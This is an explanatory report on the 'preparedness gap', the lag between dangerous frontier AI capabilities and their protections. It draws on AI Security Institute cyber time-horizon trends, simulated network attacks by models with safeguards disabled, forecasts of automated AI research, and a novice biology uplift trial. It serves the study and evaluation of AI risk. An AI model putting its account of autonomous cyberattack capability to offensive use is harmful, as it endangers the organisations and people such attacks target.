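# The preparedness gap: readiness for dangerous AI capabilities that may arrive quickly

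## What the preparedness gap is

The preparedness gap is the time during which a dangerous capability of an AI system is available but the protections it requires are unfinished. A dangerous capability is one that could enable severe harm, such as the ability to break into well-defended computers or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The protections range from filters inside a company's chatbot to laws and emergency powers. Many take months or years to put in place, and leading AI models can acquire a new ability in less time.

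Statutes in California and New York treat a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

### Models, tests and safeguards

The preparedness gap concerns general-purpose AI models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of data. Unlike older programs, which did one fixed job, they can write code, answer questions about chemistry or operate a computer. Researchers call the most capable of them frontier models, and a small number of companies build these, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at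 hundreds of millions of dollars. A model's abilities come from training, sometimes unpredictably, rather than from code written by hand, so a developer has to test a model to learn what it can do.

Such a test is called an evaluation. Some evaluations consist of written questions. Others more closely resemble the harmful act itself. Anterola and colleagues draw on one in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. A third kind measures uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

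A safeguard is a measure that makes it less likely or less harmful for a model to be misused, be stolen or act in unintended ways. Some safeguards, such as monitors that look for dangerous requests, govern how a model is used. Others protect its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so they cannot recall the model and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

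Developers describe their tests and safeguards in frontier safety frameworks, which are published documents covering the abilities a company watches for and what it will do if a model has them. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve, nine of which contained capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are due (a form of if-then commitment). California now requires large developers to write, publish and follow such a framework.

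METR identifies three abilities as the most common concerns in these documents:

- help with biological weapons, which many companies group with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones;
- cyberattack, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- automated AI research, in which models speed up AI development by doing the work of expert researchers.

The policies cover these three abilities unevenly. Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons and nearly as many cover cyberattacks, but only six mention AI research. Anterola and colleagues also separate the research ability from the other two. Weapons and cyberattacks cause harm in particular ways, whereas automated research has no single route to harm and could make many other risks worse. It matters for preparedness mainly because faster research could make every other dangerous ability arrive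 sooner.

Governments run their own tests through specialised institutes. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading companies have let it examine models before release, though no law requires them to. This arrangement is fragile. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them, and that Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model.

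The American counterpart is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* at NIST, the federal standards agency. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. CAISSI also relies on voluntary agreements, and it concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and it had no permanent leader in November 2026, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Some of its basic tools are still drafts, including guidance for measuring uplift, on which NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027.

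### Measuring the gap

A simple formula relates the gap to the time that preparation takes and the time available for it:

**preparedness gap = preparation time − (warning time + head start)**

Preparation time is the time needed to finish the slowest protection that the capability calls for. Warning time runs from the first credible sign of the capability until someone who could do harm with it has it. That person may be a customer, an employee or a thief who has stolen the weights, so warning time does not necessarily end on the day of public release. The head start is preparation done before the first credible sign, measured in months of work saved. If warning time and the head start together are at least as long as preparation time, the protections are ready in time and there is no gap.

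Suppose the slowest protection takes 12 months to put in place, and the first sign comes 4 months before a dangerous user gets the capability. With no head start, 8 months are unprotected. If someone has already done 6 months of the work, the gap shrinks to 2 months. These figures are invented, and the formula illustrates how these quantities combine but isn't meant for forecasting.

Preparation time depends on which steps can happen at the same time. Parallel steps take as long as the slowest one, while the durations of sequential steps add up. For example, a developer might need 12 months to secure its model weights against theft and 4 months to build a filter for dangerous requests. If two teams work in parallel, preparation takes 12 months. It still takes 12 months if the filter team must first wait 3 months for an evaluation of what the filter must block, because the evaluation and the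 filter together take only 7. But if an outside auditor needs another 6 months to check the security work once it is complete, preparation takes 18 months.

A head start therefore helps only if it shortens the longest chain. Starting work on the filter six months early would not change this developer's gap.

The formula is a simplification. Protection and capability both increase gradually. A half-built filter stops some misuse, and a model may help an expert long before it helps a novice. People also disagree about what counts as a credible sign. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. The formula also assumes that work begins as soon as the first sign appears, which is often the least realistic part.

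### Why the gap is not the risk

The preparedness gap is a length of time, while risk is the harm to expect, so a capability that proves harmless can still have had a gap. To calculate the expected harm, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts in a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. They do this for each route to harm, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. If nobody makes an attempt, the expected harm is zero however long the protections are missing. Two unprotected months with hundreds of capable attackers may therefore cause more harm than eight months with none.

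Harm is what matters, but the gap is worth measuring partly because harm is so hard to estimate. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from a worldwide baseline of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they treat their figures for the effect of AI as illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they find the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold. By contrast, a company's records can often show how many months a safeguard took to build and whether it was ready when a model came out.

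### Older ideas that resemble it

Policymakers face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The preparedness gap can remain even after the uncertainty is resolved. Everyone may agree that a capability is dangerous and that a certain safeguard would contain it, but the safeguard may still take a year to build. The two problems are connected because officials who wait for proof lose months in which they could have been preparing. Whether waiting is a mistake depends on how harmful false alarms are, and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) judges that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too soon.

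David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described an earlier version of the evidence dilemma in 1980. He argued that society can control a technology most easily when it is young, but at that stage knows too little about its harms to justify control. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). A modern restatement in *Social Control of Technological Risks* is that the conditions for knowing about a harm are often in tension with the conditions for controlling it.

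Collingridge's difficulty comes from entrenchment, as people build their work and investments around a technology until changing it becomes expensive. A preparedness gap can occur without entrenchment. A filter needed in January may be just as easy to build in December, but by then it is eleven months late. Releasing an open-weight model is closer to Collingridge's case, except that the developer loses control in an afternoon instead of over decades.

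Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma that, according to Genus and Stirling, later writers have neglected. They include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance tolerates error, and managing entrenchment before it sets in. All were meant to make decisions corrigible, meaning easy to correct if they turn out badly. In the terms used here, these remedies mostly shorten preparation time, because a correction that is easy and quick can safely start later. A head start instead moves the same work to an earlier date.

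The "pacing problem" is the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology, so that some activities fall under outdated rules and others under none. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, summarises discussions in which participants extended the idea beyond law. They observed that research on controlling AI trails research on making it more capable, and that technical standards are also slow to develop. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thought the four to five years it took to produce an international standard on AI risk management was far too long. If a standard like that were the slowest of the protections needed against a dangerous capability, four months of warning would leave a gap of roughly four years.

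The pacing problem compares how fast law and technology change in general, while a preparedness gap concerns one capability and the protections it needs. Law can lag far behind technology without creating a gap if companies already have adequate safeguards. There can also be a wide gap under an up-to-date law if the law requires a safeguard that nobody has built yet.

### Three cases that test the definition

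The first case is a capability that nobody foresaw. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues note that developers often discover unexpected abilities only after a model is in use. The first credible sign then comes after potential attackers have access, so warning time is negative. If three months pass before anyone notices, and preparation takes 12 months from that point, the gap is 15 months. Investigators can identify the first three months of that gap only in retrospect. The head start can still be greater than zero, because some preparation does not depend on knowing the danger. For example, a company that can withdraw a model within hours has some protection against unforeseen abilities, provided it has not published the weights.

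The formula is less accurate when experts foresee a capability for years but nobody prepares for it. If there are three years of warning and preparation takes 12 months, the formula gives no gap. But if work starts only when the capability arrives, the protections come 12 months late. The warning time should therefore include only the months people use to prepare.

Anthropic's framework is a mild example of a question left open. According to Anterola and colleagues, an earlier version named sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible source of serious risk but left both the threshold and the required safeguards undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category without settling either. The plan for a binding commitment lapsed, but Anthropic continued to test for the ability.

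In the last case, the capability arrives before the protections, but nobody ever misuses it. The definition has to count this gap in full because the possible reasons for the absence of harm look alike from outside. Perhaps nobody tried, or somebody tried and could not obtain the materials, or the model was never as helpful as its test results implied. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, who report those decisions, add that it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold back people who want such weapons. A developer in that position has to decide on its safeguards before it knows whether the danger is real, and it may still not know after a year without misuse.

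## How much warning capability trends give

Preparing for a danger before it is certain requires at least a rough estimate of when it will arrive. If an ability improves at a steady rate, past test results might provide that estimate. A reliable trend would lengthen warning time because it would be the first credible sign of danger, long before any model had the full ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to establish such a trend for cyberattacks by measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete without human help.

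### How AISI measures the trend

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a measure called the time horizon. The method has five steps:

1. AISI assembles self-contained hacking tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system.
2. It gives each task a length, which is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.
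3. Models attempt the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.
4. From the success rates, AISI estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. That length is the model's time horizon.
5. AISI plots the horizons of the most capable models over time and fits an exponential curve, which gives a doubling time.

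Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. This means that, under the token limit, AISI would expect it to succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes and resemble those in the collection. The limit keeps results comparable from year to year, but it also lowers scores. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon, because the method requires some tasks that the model fails.

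In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either estimate implied. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

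METR measures time horizons for software engineering, a broader skill that overlaps with hacking. From METR's results, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The two organisations use different tasks, so their agreement is some evidence that the pace doesn't just reflect AISI's choice of tasks. The evidence is weaker than two fully independent measurements would provide, because the organisations test some of the same models.

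### From a doubling time to a date

A doubling time becomes a waiting time once one counts the doublings between the present horizon and the target:

**months of waiting = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)**

Going from 16-minute tasks to 8-hour tasks is a 30-fold increase in the time horizon, or about 4.9 doublings. That would take about 39 months at 8 months per doubling, but only about 23 months at 4.7. AISI's revision of the doubling time between November and February therefore cut the expected warning by about 16 months.

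AISI also checked how much its February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out a single model gave a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, so the wait for 8-hour tasks would be 20 to 25 months. The range is narrow, but the check covers only models that AISI had already tested, and the next two models did not fit the pattern.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025. Starting from that date, models would reach 8-hour tasks around the end of 2028 on the slower curve and in the summer of 2027 on the faster one. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced about six months later, in early April 2026, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit.

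That comparison uses only six tasks, and AISI has few human timings for them. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so the collection cannot show where the newest models begin to fail. A different set of long tasks might have produced a higher or lower horizon.

METR has had the same difficulty with a larger collection of tasks. In January 2026, it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Even so, its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, as the newsletter Understanding AI noted. At 4.2 months per doubling, the ends of that interval are almost 16 months of progress apart. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

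The choice of statistical model matters too, though less. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20 percent, which is about six weeks of progress at the same rate. More long tasks would help, but AI models are improving while METR writes them. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

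### Three kinds of surprise

A trend can mislead planners by speeding up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) found an example in METR's data from before the latest models, putting the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. This kind of acceleration becomes visible over several model releases, so planners can revise their dates as it happens. The revision is largest when the target is far away. Moving from AISI's November rate to its February rate shortens each remaining doubling by 3.3 months, which is a minor loss of time with one doubling to go but a serious one with five.

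A jump off the trend allows no such adjustment, because the new model already has the ability when evaluators discover it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may have been jumps. OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text, are harder to classify. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*.

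These were two different models, and two results are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep trend. A percentage score can also exaggerate the change when many exercises are about equally difficult, because a modest improvement in skill then brings many of them within reach at once. Fouad Matin of OpenAI attributed the growing risk mainly to the models' ability to work for longer periods. OpenAI began planning as though each new model might reach its "high" level of cyber capability, without saying when one would.

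The third surprise is a capability gain without a new model. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a later checkpoint, a version saved further into the model's development. The earlier version had completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The later one completed it in 6 of 10 and was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

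More computing power can have a similar effect. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks, forty times the limit in its time-horizon tests, and believes performance would keep improving beyond that. Better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and run commands, would probably raise scores too. A trend line that includes each model only once, near its release, misses these gains. An attacker with a larger budget may therefore get more capability out of the same model than the evaluators measured.

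### The older dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps in capability before anyone measured time horizons. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which small language models did no better than chance and much larger ones did well. Wei's team called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

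Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from how the tests were scored. A test that gives credit only for a fully correct answer hides steady progress on parts of the answer. When they used measures that gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

Suppose a model attempts The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, and that it has the same, independent chance of completing each step. If it succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, it finishes the whole attack in about 3 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step it finishes 19 percent of attempts, and at 98 percent it finishes 52 percent. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry, so these figures are only illustrative. But an evaluator who records only complete attacks would see almost no successes until the model was already reliable at each step. AISI also tracks the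 average number of steps completed, which gives earlier warning.

The dispute is only partly settled. All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the original examples of sudden jumps. But in 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found some tasks on which models stayed at chance level until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain point, even with continuous scoring. Smooth curves help with preparedness only if evaluators choose the right measure of partial success before the jump, rather than finding it afterwards as an explanation. And an attacker usually needs the whole attack to work, so the danger can rise abruptly even if the underlying skill improves gradually.

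### Zero Energy and defended networks

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended network, and its designers deliberately left a route through it. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder. After Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026, AISI began building harder simulations. One of them, Zero Energy, has no planted route. It took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI expected it to remain difficult for some time, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

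Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, says its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, automated protection on each machine and a dedicated workstation for privileged administration. The models began with access to the network but no login credentials. AISI gave them only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division.

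On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The results show no intermediate stage between failure and success. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, which outside testers were already examining in September, solved the network in every run that finished. AISI notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so the boundary depends partly on the budget. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times what AISI allows in the tests behind its trend line.

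AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the defences, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier simulations. AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the result does not add a point to the time-horizon curve. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and saw no evidence of a slowdown. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, titled its 2026 publication on the development *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

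Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company:

- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated defences, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login credentials, because it worked badly inside the simulation.
- A router error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, as if they had already broken into part of the network.

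The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to navigate but fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do, since better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve it.

Another evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, was more cautious about the same kind of target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluations do not necessarily conflict, because "hardened" can describe very different systems and the router error helped the models in Zero Energy.

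Irregular's separate scores suggest one reason for caution. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent in simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 percent. But its evasion score was barely higher, at 52 percent compared with Sol's 51. Zero Energy had no live defenders, so it could not measure evasion against them. Matin said in 2025 that "any defended environment" would catch long brute-force attacks fairly easily, but AISI's newest result still doesn't cover such an environment. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulations.

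AISI also says that its trend does not give the date on which AI will cross any particular capability threshold. For example, a developer might set the threshold at a model that enables a novice to disrupt a power grid. Nobody knows what time horizon that corresponds to, or whether a time horizon is even the right measure, because the novice would also need access to the target and a way to avoid its defenders. The formula can be used to calculate when the curve reaches eight hours, but showing that a model with that time horizon is dangerous requires separate evidence.

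### Forecasting automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, encountered this problem when trying to predict when AI development would be automated. Its original model used METR's time horizons to predict the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in that method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). They did not know which time horizon would correspond to such a coder, or whether any finite horizon would. Forecasters also disagreed about whether each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the one before, and the answer could change the predicted date enormously.

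They therefore added other evidence, especially estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers' work. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

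METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the most influential of the many pieces of evidence behind the change. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

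The group has also erred in the other direction. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described how AI might develop through 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. The group's dates also change a lot between updates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. A developer cannot use a forecast that shifts by more than a year in a quarter to judge whether a safeguard that takes a year to build will be ready in time.

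There are good reasons to doubt the November dates in particular. Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The estimated acceleration also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that growth in the computing power used for experiments could also explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the main cause, but did not rule out this one. A company has good reason to run more experiments when its researchers become more productive, so the effects of computing power and productivity are difficult to separate.

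Tadepalli also doubts the reported gains in individual productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its frontier models. When OpenAI gave its researchers a similar choice, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of headcount to use frontier AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, this implies that each researcher works about 1.3 times faster and that overall progress is only 10 to 12 percent faster. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is only a little larger.

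The weakest inference is from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts at everything. METR studied only AI research, and Tadepalli points out that progress in other fields may depend on data that a faster research team cannot easily collect. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research now looks much closer, but still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will limit progress after that.

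The preparedness gap depends more on the size and duration of the acceleration than on its cause. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast, an ability that was 12 months away is now 6 months away, whether the extra speed comes from AI assistance or from more experiments. But the cause would affect how long the acceleration lasts. Computing power for experiments costs money and eventually runs short, whereas AI that improves AI research could shorten the warning time again with each new model.

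## Whether tests can show in time that a capability is dangerous

Faster progress also leaves less time to find out which new abilities are dangerous. A developer can measure a new model's test scores quickly, but a high score is only partial evidence that the model could cause harm. Gathering the rest of the evidence may take longer than building the next model.

### From a test score to harm

Anyone who infers danger from a test score is making four claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

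| Claim | Evidence in biology | Evidence in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the relevant knowledge | Written questions about laboratory methods | Written questions about software flaws |
| It can apply that knowledge to a practical task | Experts' grades for the plans it writes | Working attacks on software in a test environment |
| It gives a real person uplift | A trial of people with and without the model | A comparison of attackers with and without the model |
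| Someone uses the help to cause harm | Records of attempts and what stopped them | Records of attacks and what stopped them |

The argument from a test result to real danger can fail at several points. A model may correctly describe how a laboratory technique works but be unable to explain why a particular attempt went wrong. It may be able to explain the failure when an expert supplies the relevant details, but not when a novice doesn't know which details matter. A novice who does learn the technique still needs materials, equipment and the intent to do harm.

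Evidence for the later claims is also slower and more expensive to collect. Software can mark written questions automatically, but a laboratory trial takes months. Nobody can test the final claim directly without risking the harm, so developers combine several kinds of test. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic used automated evaluations, uplift trials, and experts who probed the model for dangerous help.

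### Why failing a test is more informative than passing it

If a model fails a rule-out test, that is good evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. Written questions work well as rule-out tests while models are weak. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing cells is unlikely to guide a novice through making a virus, so a developer can stop testing at that point. If the model answers every question correctly, it may or may not be able to guide the novice.

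The best tests for ruling out a dangerous capability are easier than the harmful act, because a model that fails at something easier will probably fail at the act too. But harmless models also learn to pass easy tests early.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a passed test as a lower bound on a model's abilities. The model can do what it did in the test, but it is unclear how much of that ability carries over to other settings. A model may fail a test because the evaluators did not try hard enough, for example by giving it too small a computing budget.

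An invented example shows how much a result should change a developer's mind. Suppose that 10 percent of new models have a certain dangerous capability. A test detects it in 90 percent of the models that have it, but also gives a positive result for 20 percent of those that don't. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 | 180 | 270 |
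| Negative result | 10 | 720 | 730 |

Of the 270 models that test positive, 90 are dangerous, or 33 percent. Of the 730 that test negative, 10 are dangerous, or 1.4 percent. The test is fairly accurate, yet a positive result is twice as likely to be false as true, because most models are harmless.

A positive result should lead to a slower and more direct test. While that test runs, the developer has good reason to start on the protection that takes longest to put in place, but it would be wrong to announce that the model is dangerous. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, a second positive result raises the chance of danger to 69 percent and a negative one lowers it to 6 percent. Two sets of written questions would not meet the condition of unrelated errors, because a model that knows the textbook answers will pass both.

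After a negative result, the developer can usually release the model without special safeguards against that danger. But even 1.4 percent may be too high if the harm is severe enough. A negative result also goes out of date, so the developer should test again after more training, or when users get better tools or larger computing budgets.

A positive result becomes almost useless when a test is saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Suppose that, as models improve, the share of harmless models that test positive rises from 20 percent to 95 percent, and the share of dangerous models that test positive rises from 90 percent to 99 percent. The chance that a model with a positive result is dangerous is then 10.4 percent, compared with 10 percent before the test. A negative result would still be informative, but fewer than one model in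 twenty would produce it.

### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low, but the tests didn't support a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

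Anthropic had also supported an extensive laboratory trial but considered the results ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available when they finish. Given this uncertainty, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments to act, but found that its internal uncertainty made its public case weak.

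### The trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind shows what it takes to gather direct evidence and how much that evidence can establish. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helped beginners with laboratory work related to making a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

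Hong and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. The participants then worked alone, with a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each one came from.

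Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed all three. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is well within what chance would produce.

The secondary results were more favourable to AI:

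- The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group.
- The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, which is a significant difference.
- The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.
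- When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

The result for regular attenders deserves some caution, because excluding people who dropped out can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. After the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). A large uplift is therefore unlikely, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

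The chat records may explain why the models scored high on biology tests but did not help people complete more work. The models gave useful step-by-step help with growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, errors a beginner was unlikely to notice. People who used AI more did not do better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a physical technique that text can only describe.

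#### How much the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

A null result from such a trial settles little, as an extension of the earlier example shows. Suppose that written tests have left a 33 percent chance that a model doubles a novice's odds and a 67 percent chance that it has no effect. If the trial also has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, finding no significant difference lowers the 33 percent only to about 25 percent. The pooled estimate and the step-by-step results contain more information than this, but they do not rule out a moderate effect either.

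The trial also covered only some of the steps needed to make a weapon. The work was easier than a real attacker's would be because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. But a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and might be better at getting help from AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

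The trial's results appeared on February 18, 2026, almost six months after it ended. At the start, participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived during the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in its last week. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 appeared in November, about halfway between the end of the trial and publication. Mythos Preview followed less than two months after publication. The trial remains good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but a developer deciding on safeguards for a model in 2026 would have had to guess how far the results still applied.

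A shorter trial would give results sooner but produce fewer successes to compare, because eight weeks of laboratory work were already too short for most participants to finish. Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise without lengthening the laboratory work, although it would cost more. Measuring intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, also provides more information about people who don't finish.

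### Judging Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

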